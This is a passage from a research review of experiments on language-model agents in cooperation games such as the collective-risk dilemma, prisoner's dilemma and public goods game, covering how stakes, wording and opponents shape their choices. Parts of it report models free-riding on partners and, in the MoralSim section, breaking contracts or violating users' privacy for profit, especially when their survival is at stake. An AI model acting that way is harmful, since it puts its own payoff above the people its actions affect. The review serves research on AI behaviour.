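The stated goal matters too. GovSim tells its fishermen to maximise their long-run income, so a model that follows the instruction well should avoid overfishing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give their models no goal. A reasoning model that recognises the exercise may assume, as textbooks do, that each player maximises its own payoff, while an ordinary model may assume that it should be helpful. Some of the difference in their behaviour would then come from what they assume about the goal. Affonso also planned to vary the goal but didn't do so at scale.

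This explanation doesn't cover o3's failure to share information, because the prompt explicitly gave o3 a cooperative goal. Unless o3 misunderstood what sending a piece of information involved, its failure is the best evidence here that a capable model can fall short of a cooperative goal for reasons other than incompetence.

Which model earns more can also depend on whether the models play in separate or mixed groups. In Li and Shirado's ten-round version of their game, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. When the two models played together, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them. GPT-4o then reduced its contributions and o1 raised its own, but groups with two of each still ended up cooperating less than half the time.

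Yadav and colleagues tested only groups of identical agents, so if one agent tended to wait for the other side to go first, they all did. A single o3 agent among nine copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro might get its answers promptly and have little reason to bargain. Affonso's larger Claude models never played another language model, so their high scores don't show whether they would keep cooperating with one that took advantage of them.

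## Experiments that change what is at stake

A selfish player should care whether its chance of losing everything is 10 or 90 per cent, but not whether the payoffs are in dollars or in cents. Varying the stakes can therefore show whether a model responds to consequences or only to how the prompt looks. In the most detailed experiment of this kind, most models contributed the same amount towards a shared target whatever the risk, and most contributed even when there was no risk.

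### The same payment at every risk

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games of the collective-risk dilemma, in which six players with 40 units each may lose their savings if the group doesn't contribute 120 units in total. The researchers tested Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B, both in versions that don't reason before answering, along with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They wanted models that a company might run in large numbers, and none of the five was among the strongest available when the paper appeared in October 2026.

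In the first set of games, six copies of one model played at eleven levels of risk, ten times at each.

| Mean payment per player (out of 40) | Risk 0 | Risk 0.1 | Risk 0.5 | Risk 0.9 | Games with some risk that reached 120 | Share of best possible payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.2 | 100 of 100 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100 of 100 | 21% |
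| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 77 of 100 | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 2 of 100 | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 100 of 100 | 80% |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 or 20 | 20 | – | 0% |

Every model except Grok contributed about the fair share of 20 units at every positive risk. Almost all of Gemini's players contributed exactly 2 units in each of the ten rounds, which is ideal when the risk is above one half and wasteful when it is below. By contrast, human groups in the original version of this experiment reached the target in half of their games at a risk of 0.9 and in none at 0.1.

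Grok and Qwen lost much more than the others, Grok because its players contributed too much and Qwen because its players stopped too early. Grok's groups usually reached the 120-unit target in about the seventh round, but each player then contributed another 13 units on average. At a risk of 0.9, Grok's players ended with about 2 units each, when they could have expected 4 by never contributing. Qwen's players contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds, but 95 per cent of them contributed nothing in the tenth. Every one of those groups would have reached the target if its players had contributed the same amount again.

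### Why paying at zero risk looks like a habit

At zero risk, 240 of the 300 players paid something, even though there was no loss to prevent. The other 60 were all copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. Neither caution nor goodwill can explain a payment that prevents no loss, and neither can rivalry, because a player who pays falls behind those who don't.

Payments at low but positive risk are weaker evidence. At a risk of 0.1, a very cautious player might prefer a certain 20 units from reaching the target to an average of 36 from paying nothing. Huynh and colleagues calculate that this preference requires a relative risk aversion of at least 0.85, on a standard scale where zero means caring only about the average. A player at 1 or above would choose the certain 20 over any option that could leave it with nothing. Such a player would pay nothing at zero risk and 20 at every other level, as Luna did.

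"Habit" here describes only what the models did, not how they decided. The prompt may also have encouraged them to pay. It described the target as something the group "must" reach and called the pool a "climate account" and the loss a "disaster". It never stated the players' goal, so a model could reasonably have assumed that its job was to reach the target.

Huynh and colleagues tested this by replacing the loaded words with plain ones, then adding that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff".

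| Mean payment (out of 40) | Zero risk, original prompt | Zero risk, plain wording | Zero risk, goal stated | Risk 0.1, goal stated | Risk 0.9, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

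Plain wording made little difference, but stating the goal almost eliminated payments by Claude and Gemini when the risk was zero. Both models were evidently capable of working out that paying was pointless. Without a stated goal, they seem to have treated contributing their share as part of the task. Grok kept paying nearly everything even when the prompt specified that only its own cash mattered, which no sensible reading of the task explains.

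Once given the goal, only Luna paid little at low risk and the fair share at high risk. This also counts against the idea that strong caution had produced its earlier payments, since a player that cautious would have kept paying 20 at a risk of 0.1. Most of Luna's players still paid something at that risk, but no group reached the target, so their payments were wasted. Qwen's groups never reached the target either. At a risk of 0.9, its players paid 10.1 units each and could expect to keep only about 3.

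Huynh and colleagues tried only one wording of the goal, and never told the players to maximise the group's payoff. The drop in payments at zero risk could therefore come from having any clear goal about money, rather than a selfish one. A group-payoff goal should also reduce payments to zero then, which makes it an easy test to add.

The original prompt also mentioned an average of 2 units per player per round, and gave paying 2 every round as an example. Deleting both phrases didn't make any model pay less. Qwen's average payment rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units and Grok's from 35.1 to 40, so the phrases had kept these two models' payments lower. Without them, Qwen's groups reached the target in all 30 games, but overpaying reduced their expected payoff from 10.8 to 5.2 units per player. Grok's overpayment also depended on the prompt's wording, and one rewording that kept all the rules and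 both phrases lowered its average payment to 20.6 units.

### Right answers and unchanged play

The models might have paid the same at every risk because they couldn't work out what the risk meant. To check, Huynh and colleagues questioned the player in the first seat during 150 of the games, in separate calls that didn't affect play. For one question, the player had to say which of two plans gave more cash on average: paying 2 every round and reaching the target, or paying nothing and missing it.

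All five models answered every question about the rules correctly. When asked whether paying nothing would earn more, Claude was right every time, Gemini 99 per cent of the time and Luna 84 per cent. At a risk of 0.1, these three nearly always said that it would, yet they paid 20.1 units on average at that risk and 20.3 at a risk of 0.9. Qwen said in all 90 of its answers that paying nothing was better, which is wrong at high risk, but it kept paying.

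A player can know which plan earns more and choose the other without contradiction, as long as nobody has told it to earn as much as possible. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude and Gemini also paid about 20 units at a risk of 0.1 when the prompt stated that goal. The format of the two requests may also have mattered. The model had to output only its decision when making a move, but when answering a question it was told to write nothing after the answer, which seems to leave more room for working things out first. Letting the models calculate before each move would show whether the gap is really between knowledge and action.

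The questions also left out zero risk, where caution couldn't have justified a payment. A very cautious player could have answered them all correctly and still paid its share at every risk they covered.

### Partners who follow a script

In each of 1,000 games, one model played with five scripted partners. Depending on the game, the partners always paid 0, always paid 2, always paid 4, or copied the group's average. The model didn't know that they were following a script, but it saw all their moves. Paying nothing is the best reply both to partners who never pay and to partners who always pay 4, but no model did that in any of the 500 games with those partners.

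| Mean payment by the model | Partners never pay: total | Partners always pay 4: total | Partners never pay: after the target was out of reach | Partners always pay 4: after the pool was full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 20.4 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 32.9 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

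Paying in the first few rounds is reasonable for a player who is still finding out how its partners behave. That doesn't justify payments made after the outcome was certain. Claude, Gemini and Luna made almost none of these late payments, while Qwen and Grok made them in nearly every game. Some may be arithmetic mistakes, because the prompt listed past payments without adding them up, but Claude, Gemini and Luna had the same information and stopped paying.

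For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in payments, while the risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5 per cent. For a player that always chose the best reply, risk would have explained half of the variation. These models adjusted to what they saw others doing and largely ignored the risk stated in the prompt. Grok's payments depended mostly on its own first move. It opened with 4 units in about half of its games and then usually kept paying that amount.

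The model played 186 of the 1,000 games perfectly. In all 186, the best total was 20, which was the fair share it tended to contribute anyway.

Qwen's last-round behaviour shows how much a fixed pattern can lower a player's payoff. In 47 of 50 games with five partners who always paid 2, Qwen paid 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, leaving the pool 2 units short. At a risk of 0.9, skipping that payment saves Qwen 2 units but lowers its expected payoff from 20 to 2.2. It also gives Qwen an expected lead of only 0.2 units over each partner, and a player trying to beat its partners would have had no reason to pay in the first nine rounds. Qwen's refusal to pay seems to depend on the round number, since it skipped the last payment just as often when the group needed it as when the group didn't.

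### Groups that fail by one payment

In self-play, Gemini's groups always reached the target. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of the six Gemini players with Qwen, only 11 of 30 groups did. Groups of five Luna players and one Qwen succeeded in 9 of 30 games, compared with 78 per cent for groups made up only of Luna. The five Gemini players contribute a total of exactly 100 units and Qwen usually contributes 18, so the group falls 2 units short of the 120 target and may lose everything.

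Groups of one Qwen player and either five Claude or five Grok players succeeded in all 30 games, because Claude and Grok habitually paid more than their share. This extra money is wasted in self-play, but in a mixed group it can cover another player's shortfall. Huynh and colleagues calculate that 298 of the 323 failed mixed groups containing Qwen would have succeeded if Qwen had paid 2 instead of 0 in the last round, with every other move unchanged.

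Most models also contributed less when they had generous partners. Luna contributed 10.5 units beside five Grok players, compared with 19.1 beside five players of other models. Gemini contributed 14.6 and Claude 16.1, mainly because they stopped once the pool was full. In the games that Luna and Grok shared, Luna earned 14.5 units more per player than Grok did. Luna cut its contributions even while the pool was still short, so it benefited from Grok's generosity. A selfish player would do the same, so this doesn't show that Luna was playing to finish ahead.

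### Which model selection favours

Companies may keep the agents that earn most and drop the others. Huynh and colleagues simulated this using the payoffs from their mixed games. One agent at a time compares its earnings with another's and may copy that agent's type. The probability of copying is about 73 per cent if the other agent earned one unit more and 27 per cent if it earned one unit less. New types appear so rarely that each either takes over the population or dies out before the next one appears.

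When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen, because the player who contributes least in a group earns the most. At a risk of 0.9, groups reached the target in 47 per cent of games under selection, compared with 76 per cent if each model were equally likely to take over.

In a population of 30 that played in random groups of six, selection favoured Gemini at risks of 0.5 and 0.9. Agents could now copy players from other groups, so reaching the target mattered more. This shift to Gemini appeared once the population had seven or eight members. At a risk of 0.1, selection favoured Qwen in both populations.

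The single group is in effect a contest for rank, even if no member wants to win. An operator who compares agents only with their own teammates would reward the same behaviour as one who told them to beat each other. Comparing agents across many teams reduces this problem.

The winners stayed the same when Huynh and colleagues resampled the games or strengthened selection, but changed when they weakened selection or removed one candidate. The scripted, mixed and simulated results all come from the original prompt, which states no goal. Since one sentence about the goal changed several models' payments so much, it could also change which model wins. The whole study covers one game, in English, played ten times per condition.

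### Multiplying every payoff

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, changed only the size of the penalties in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Copies of a model played suspects under interrogation who had to keep their penalties low. Each received a penalty of 2 if they cooperated with each other and 6 if they both defected. If only one defected, it received 0 and the other received 10. The researchers multiplied all four penalties by the same factor, ranging from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the best choice unchanged for a player who cares only about the penalties.

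The study used 10,000 games in five languages. Four of the five models also appeared in the collective-risk experiment, with GPT-5.4 Nano in place of Luna. Each player's prompt described the player as either cooperative or selfish.

| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest cooperation at any scale | Effect of "cooperative" rather than "selfish", two smallest scales | Same effect, larger scales |
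|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | −22.2 points | +20.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | −13.5 points | +1.8 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | −45.6 points | +22.4 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | −91.1 points | −67.9 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | −44.1 points | −30.3 points |

Grok changed most, from mainly defecting when the penalties were tiny to cooperating in up to 91 per cent of its decisions when they were larger. GPT-5.4 Nano also cooperated more as the penalties grew, then levelled off, while Qwen cooperated slightly less. Most of the change came at or below the original scale, and raising the penalties to a thousand times that scale had no consistent effect across the models.

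Grok's pattern is the reverse of what a fixed preference for cooperating would produce. Suppose a model treats cooperating as worth an extra 3 points, whatever the game. At the original scale, cooperating earns 2 or 4 points less per round than defecting, depending on the partner's move. The difference is at most 0.04 points at the smallest scale and at least 2,000 at the largest, so the model would cooperate when the payoffs were small and defect when they were large.

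The way the numbers were written is a more likely explanation, since most penalties at the smallest scales were decimals below 1, which rarely appear as payoffs in text. Han and colleagues offer this as one of several possible causes that their design can't separate. Stating the same penalty as 5 cents in one prompt and 0.05 dollars in another would help isolate this cause, because only the notation would change.

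At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt's personality line called them selfish than when it called them cooperative, and Qwen and Grok did so at larger scales as well. In a story about an interrogation, "cooperative" may suggest cooperating with the interrogator, which means betraying the other suspect. But that wouldn't explain why Claude and Gemini reversed their response at larger scales.

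The Arabic and Chinese prompts described the payoffs as penalties but told the players to maximise a reward, which makes differences between languages hard to interpret. This contradiction can't explain the main result, because four of the five models were most sensitive to scale in English. A cooperation rate measured with one set of payoffs therefore may not hold for another, even if the two games are mathematically identical.

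### Stories about war and medicine

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) described serious consequences in words. They had GPT-5.1 turn the entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of dangers from AI, into 1,535 two-player scenarios on topics such as military escalation, election manipulation and medical malpractice. In one, the defence minister of a mid-sized state must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice.

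Each scenario follows one of six standard games, including the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt. In Chicken, each side wants the other to give way, but both suffer disaster if neither does. In the Stag Hunt, both sides do best if they both take a risk, but a side that takes it alone does worst. Fifteen models each played both sides, and reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61 per cent of cases.

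| Share of scenarios with the best joint outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 70% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 84% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 90% | 72% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 88% | 72% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% | 46% |
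| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% | 35% |
| Qwen3 30B | 13% | 44% | 38% | 33% |
| Average of all 15 models | 47% | 77% | 57% | 61% |

A low score in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't necessarily mean that a model is indifferent to harm. In the printed scenario, the minister speaks in the first person and wants a decision, so the model is in effect advising one side. Faster deployment is better for that side whatever the rival does, so a model that recommends it may be serving its client faithfully while harming everyone else.

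Chicken and the Stag Hunt help distinguish selfish play from rivalrous play. A rivalrous player would refuse to give way in Chicken and take the safe option in the Stag Hunt, because neither choice can leave it with less than the other side. Gemini 3 Flash rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma but did very well in the other two games, so it looks selfish on its client's behalf rather than rivalrous. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3 30B scored low in all three games. Rivalry could explain this, but so could distrust in the Stag Hunt and a gamble in Chicken that the other side would back down.

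Cobben and colleagues also tested how much the games' presentation mattered. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories reduced the share of best joint outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken by 10.6 percentage points on average. The share fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models and Gemini 3 Flash but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. When given only the payoffs, without a story, the models defected on each other in about 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas.

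The seriousness of the consequences may have little to do with why models cooperate more when given the story, because removing the story also removes the roles, the moral language and the client. All the stories were meant to be grave, so a better test would keep the weapons scenario's structure but replace the weapons with something trivial, such as two cafés deciding whether to limit their opening hours. The main results combine cases of different severity, but researchers could compare milder cases with worse ones using the scenarios' severity ratings, which run from 1 to 10.

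The order of the options affected games in which both sides had to pick the same one. Models succeeded about 85 per cent of the time when the order was fixed, but their success rate fell by 10.5 percentage points when it was random. Part of their success with a fixed order had come from both copies of a model choosing the first option. The rate fell by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

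Cobben and colleagues then tested six models with added text describing arrangements that might improve the outcome. The share of best joint outcomes was 62 per cent at baseline. Binding contracts raised it by 3 percentage points, and a trusted mediator raised it by 31. The mediator recommends an action to each side, so some of the improvement with a mediator may come from models following a recommendation. But in Chicken, collisions rose from 6 per cent to 38 per cent with contracts and 26 per cent with messages. Many models that were told the other side would give way decided not to give way themselves, which is the selfish response.

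### When the profitable choice is also wrong

In most resource games, the selfish choice costs the other players money but breaks no moral rule. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann et al., 2025) introduced MoralSim, which places the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game in settings where the most profitable move requires doing something unethical, such as breaking a contract or violating users' privacy.

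The tested models, which date from 2025 or earlier, didn't consistently choose the ethical action over the profitable one. They differed sharply, and the more capable ones weren't generally more ethical. Their choices depended strongly on the game and on whether the agent's survival was at stake. The long strategy simulations increase this survival pressure by including elimination and war.

MoralSim adds a reason to cooperate that is unrelated to the other player's payoff. A model that keeps a contract may be following a rule about promises, and one that protects users' data may be acting for the benefit of people outside the game. Neither choice shows that the model would leave fish in a lake for its neighbours. A model that breaks the contract for money puts its own payoff above the rule, but it may not be trying to beat the other player.

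### Which models respond to larger consequences

Larger consequences changed behaviour in some models, but the same model could react strongly to one kind of change and ignore another. Grok 4.20's cooperation varied by 64 percentage points when only the size of the numbers changed, which should have made no difference. In the collective-risk game, it paid most of its money at every level of risk, although the difference between safety and near-certain loss should have mattered a great deal. GPT-5.6 Luna came closest to responding to the actual risk, but only when prompted to care about its own cash. With the same instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite distinguished no risk from some risk, but not a small risk from a large one.

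The models reacted most clearly to a worse outcome in the high-stakes stories. DeepSeek V3.2 reached the best joint outcome in 8 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas and 87 per cent of Chicken games, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 18 and 91 per cent. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst result for both players, so a selfish player who fears that the other won't back down should give way.

These models differ from those in the collective-risk game, but how each experiment presents the consequences may also matter. The stories describe in words the outcome of each pair of choices, while the collective-risk game leaves the player to work out from a percentage whether paying is worthwhile. If that calculation is the obstacle, adding the average payoff of each plan to the prompt should make Claude and Gemini pay less at a risk of 0.1, much as telling GovSim's agents the sustainable catch often stopped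 them from overfishing. If they still paid 20 units, difficulty with the calculation would not explain their choice.

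## Experiments that change only the wording

Changing a game's wording can change how a model plays it, even when every payoff stays the same. In the collective-risk game, adding one sentence to say that only a player's own cash mattered almost stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from paying at zero risk. Replacing loaded words with plain ones changed little. Researchers often call both changes framing, but only the first gives a player a new goal, and so a good reason to act differently.

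### What a prompt can change while the payoffs stay fixed

| What changes | Example | Does a player have reason to play differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and story | The other players are "teammates" or "rivals" | No, unless the story implies consequences outside the game |
| Stated goal | Maximise your own earnings | Yes |
| Identity of the others | The opponent is a copy of the model | Sometimes, because it affects what the opponent is likely to do |
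| Language | Vietnamese instead of English | No |
| Advice on how to play | Match low bids and punish high ones | Only if the player wouldn't have thought of it |

An assigned personality, such as "You are selfish", works much like a stated goal, except that the model has to infer what a selfish player would do. Stories are harder to classify, because a model told that it is playing with a friend may act as if the friendship will continue after the game. The story would then add a payoff that is not in the table of points.

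Changing only the labels or language of a game is the cleanest way to test whether wording alone affects how an agent plays. But most experiments change the labels or language together with a goal or a piece of advice.

### Teammates and rivals

Teo presented the four-player public goods game in three ways, with identical rules and payoffs. In the neutral prompt, the game is described as a decision task. In the cooperative prompt, the players are "teammates working together" and are told that everyone does better when the team puts in more. In the competitive prompt, the players are "competing over 10 rounds to earn the most tokens for yourself" and are warned that they share any tokens in the pot with their rivals.

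Unlike the other two, the competitive prompt asks for a decision "aiming to maximise your own earnings", so it changes the goal as well as the label. That goal is selfish but doesn't require beating the other players, though a model could read "earn the most tokens" as an instruction to finish first.

Teo combined the three prompts with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, five levels of randomness in the output and two degrees of numerical compression. He also compared base models, which only continue a text, with instruction-tuned ones, which are further trained to follow requests. This gives 360 combinations, each with 24 groups of four agents.

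The paper gives the results as standardised regression coefficients. The table converts them into tokens, assuming that Teo measured contributions as a share of the 20 tokens available.

| Average effect on contributions, in tokens | First round | Rounds 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned instead of base model | +4.8 | +3.2 |
| 32 billion parameters instead of 0.5 billion | −0.6 | −1.9 |
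| Cooperative instead of neutral prompt | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Competitive instead of neutral prompt | +0.6 | +0.6 |

All four effects of the prompts could be due to chance, as could the effect of size in the first round. The competitive prompt's true effect on the first contribution probably lies between a drop of 0.1 tokens and a rise of 1.2, so the data rule out a large average drop. However, half of the combinations used base models, which may follow prompts less closely, and including them could have made the measured effect smaller.

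The average also doesn't show that small models contributed more under the competitive prompt while large ones contributed less. By a rough conversion, the competitive prompt raised the first contribution by about 3 tokens at 0.5 billion parameters and lowered it by about 2 at 32 billion. Teo concludes that a model has to be large enough to understand the framing.

The larger models may have been following the instruction to maximise their own earnings, since a selfish player in this game should contribute nothing. A player trying to beat the others should also contribute nothing, so even a much larger drop wouldn't have shown that the word "rivals" made the models treat the game as zero-sum.

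None of the settings made the models play like people over the ten rounds. Human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' contributions rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round at every size. The models' contributions fell in only a few combinations, all with the 3-billion-parameter model under the competitive prompt, and the steepest decline was 0.63 tokens a round. The models also kept contributing in the last round. Only the neutral prompt included Teo's explicit reminder that the round was the last, so he didn't test whether a model with "rivals" would defect after the reminder.

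### Four names for the same penalty

Teo's cleanest test of a label used a version of the game in which players could pay one token to take three from another member. He called this action punishing, deducting, charging a fee or assigning points, and kept its cost and effect the same each time.

| Final-round contribution, by model size | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
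| 1.5 billion parameters | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 7 billion | 13.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| 14 billion | 10.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| 32 billion | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

The label "punishment" produced the highest contributions at three of the four model sizes, the opposite of what we would expect if harsh words made the models less cooperative. The label may still have mattered, because the 14-billion-parameter model contributed almost 5 tokens more with "punishment" than with "points". Teo gives no margins of error for these figures, so some of the differences may be noise.

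Information about the other players had a much clearer effect. In a separate test, Teo told the model to suppose that each of them would contribute a certain number of tokens. For each additional token, the 32-billion-parameter model raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens, depending on the randomness setting. At those rates, raising the supposed contribution from zero to 20 tokens would raise the model's own by about 9 to 14. A selfish player would contribute nothing, however much the others gave.

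### Telling bidders that everyone can gain

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* makes a stronger claim for wording. It reports that agents running on Gemini Pro tend to cooperate when they have several rounds to play and know that the game isn't zero-sum. The main evidence comes from the bidding game described earlier, in which two agents bid for shares of a network's capacity. The paper describes four kinds of prompt:

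- Agents with instructions to maximise their profit in the current round only moved to the Nash equilibrium, where each bids 0.5.
- Agents with instructions to maximise their total profit over several rounds changed their play very slowly, and the result depended on their first, partly random, move.
- Agents without information about the number of rounds switched erratically between short-term and long-term play.
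- Agents with a prompt about collaboration lowered their bids and ended up close to the best joint outcome.

The collaboration prompt explains that agents can all gain, because if everyone lowers their bids by the same factor, they keep the same shares and pay less. But it also tells agents to aim for low bids, signal this by bidding well below the Nash equilibrium, match a low bid, and punish exploitation with a high one. An agent that follows these instructions will cooperate whether or not it understands why the game is non-zero-sum.

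No version of the prompt contains only the explanation, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the strategy advice. The paper also plots just three trials of ten rounds for this result. Testing one prompt with only the explanation and another with only the strategy advice would show which lowered the bids.

The agents at least did more than repeat the advice. In one printed example, an agent had bid 0.1 and earned 0.57, while its opponent had bid 0.2 and earned 1.13. The agent decided to stay at 0.1, reasoning that the opponent would probably lower its bid to match and that both would then earn 0.90. It could have earned about 0.94 in the next round by bidding 0.43 if the opponent had bid 0.2 again. An agent trying to finish ahead would be unlikely to have accepted half of its opponent's profit, even for one round.

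The agents seem to have cooperated as a means to higher profit. In the paper's second game, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. In one version, each firm earns 25 if both produce 5 units, which is the Nash equilibrium, and about 28 if both produce 3.75. The agents reached 3.75 by the fifth round, but in round nine one agent raised its output to 4.5, and the paper reports an exact best reply of 5.25 in the final round. A selfish player would cooperate in this way, whereas the Qwen models contributed steadily to the end.

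The experimenters also had one firm deliberately break the cooperation by producing 5.625 units. The other firm responded with 5 units, although about 4.7 would have earned it 0.1 more in profit. The extra output reduced the cheating firm's profit by about 1.8. It was a punishment of the kind that the bidding prompt recommends, though on its own it also looks like a small rivalrous move. The agent went back to 3.75 units as soon as its opponent cut output.

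Results from larger groups are another reason to doubt that knowing everyone can gain is enough for agents to cooperate. Agents in these groups cooperated when they could see one another's individual choices, but behaved erratically when they could see only the total. The paper describes this as irrational, because an agent's payoff depends only on its own choice and the total, and presents it as a sign that the models have a built-in sense of fairness.

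A simpler explanation is that the agents could no longer carry out the strategy, because they couldn't match a low bidder or punish a high one without knowing who had bid what. They apparently didn't know the number of opponents either, which makes it hard to calculate an equal share. Hiding individual bids changes the rules of a repeated game, even though it leaves the payoffs of a single round unchanged.

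### Playing against one's own name

A description of the opponent can give a player a good reason to change its choice. Suppose two players receive 10 points each, and whatever they put into a pot is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. A selfish player should normally keep everything. But a superrational player facing an exact copy of itself should contribute everything, because both then get 16 points instead of 10.

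*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used this game to test whether models behave differently when they are told they are playing against themselves. It paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3-235B, all of which newer models have since surpassed. Each game lasted 20 rounds. The prompt described the opponent either as "another AI agent" or by the model's own name. The second description was false in the first two experiments, where no model faced itself.

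Long and Teplica also varied the goal. They told each model to prioritise collective welfare, told it to maximise its own payoff, or, in the neutral prompt, gave it only the rules. With two players, this makes nine combinations. Each pair of models played 100 games per combination under each description of the opponent. The table shows the results when both players had the same goal.

| Change in contribution (out of 10) when the opponent has the model's own name | Both collective | Both neutral | Both selfish |
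|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first experiment | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, first experiment | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, first experiment | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, first experiment | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 |
| GPT-4o, second experiment | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, second experiment | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, second experiment | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
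| Qwen3-235B, second experiment | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

In the first experiment, selfish players contributed 2 to 3 points more when they thought they were facing themselves, which fits superrational reasoning. But players with a collective goal contributed less, which the theory doesn't predict, because a model that cares about total welfare should contribute everything in either case. Long and Teplica suggest that these players may have been wary of an opponent as capable as themselves. The models seldom wrote about what it meant to play against themselves, so there is little direct evidence for either explanation.

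In the second experiment, Long and Teplica had Gemini 2.5 Flash reword the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name every round, and no longer asked for reasons before each contribution. Averaged over all models and combinations of goals, the size of the effect fell from 1.8 points to 0.4, and its direction reversed in 14 of the 36 cases. Long and Teplica describe the effect as conserved, though slightly less pronounced, which understates the change in their own figures.

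The constant reminders may account for part of the original effect. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 complained of the seventh reminder about its opponent, "with increasing emphasis on the competitive framing", although the repeated text had not become more competitive. Such remarks were rare, but they show that repeating a neutral message can lead a model to see a contest in it.

In a third experiment, four copies of the same model really did play together. The results differed from model to model:

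- Claude Sonnet 4 with a collective goal contributed up to 2.5 points more when it knew that it was playing with itself, the opposite of its response in the first two experiments.
- Qwen3 with a selfish goal also contributed up to 2.5 points more.
- Llama 4 Maverick with a selfish goal stopped contributing earlier and gave less.
- GPT-4o showed no significant difference.

The experiments also lack a condition in which the opponent has another model's name. GPT-4o might respond to "Claude Sonnet 4" just as it does to "GPT-4o", because either name is more specific than "another AI agent". The results therefore show that models react to a named opponent, but not that they react to recognising themselves.

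### Assigned personalities

In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large that they were either cooperative or selfish. The models then played ten-round games in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin. In the prisoner's dilemma, two selfish agents reliably incurred high penalties because both defected, and selfish agents exploited cooperative ones.

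The second game, the Battle of the Sexes, shows that a selfish personality doesn't always help a model score well. Two players each choose between two options. If they choose the same one, they get 10 and 7 points or 7 and 10, depending on the option, and if their choices differ, both get nothing. Models with a selfish personality coordinated much less often and earned low payoffs as a result.

A selfish player that expects its opponent to hold firm should give way, because 7 points are better than none. A rivalrous player would rather both players got nothing than finish three points behind. Rivalry could therefore explain the failures to coordinate, but so could selfishness, if each player expected the other to give way. The models may also have been acting out a stubborn character because the prompt called them selfish.

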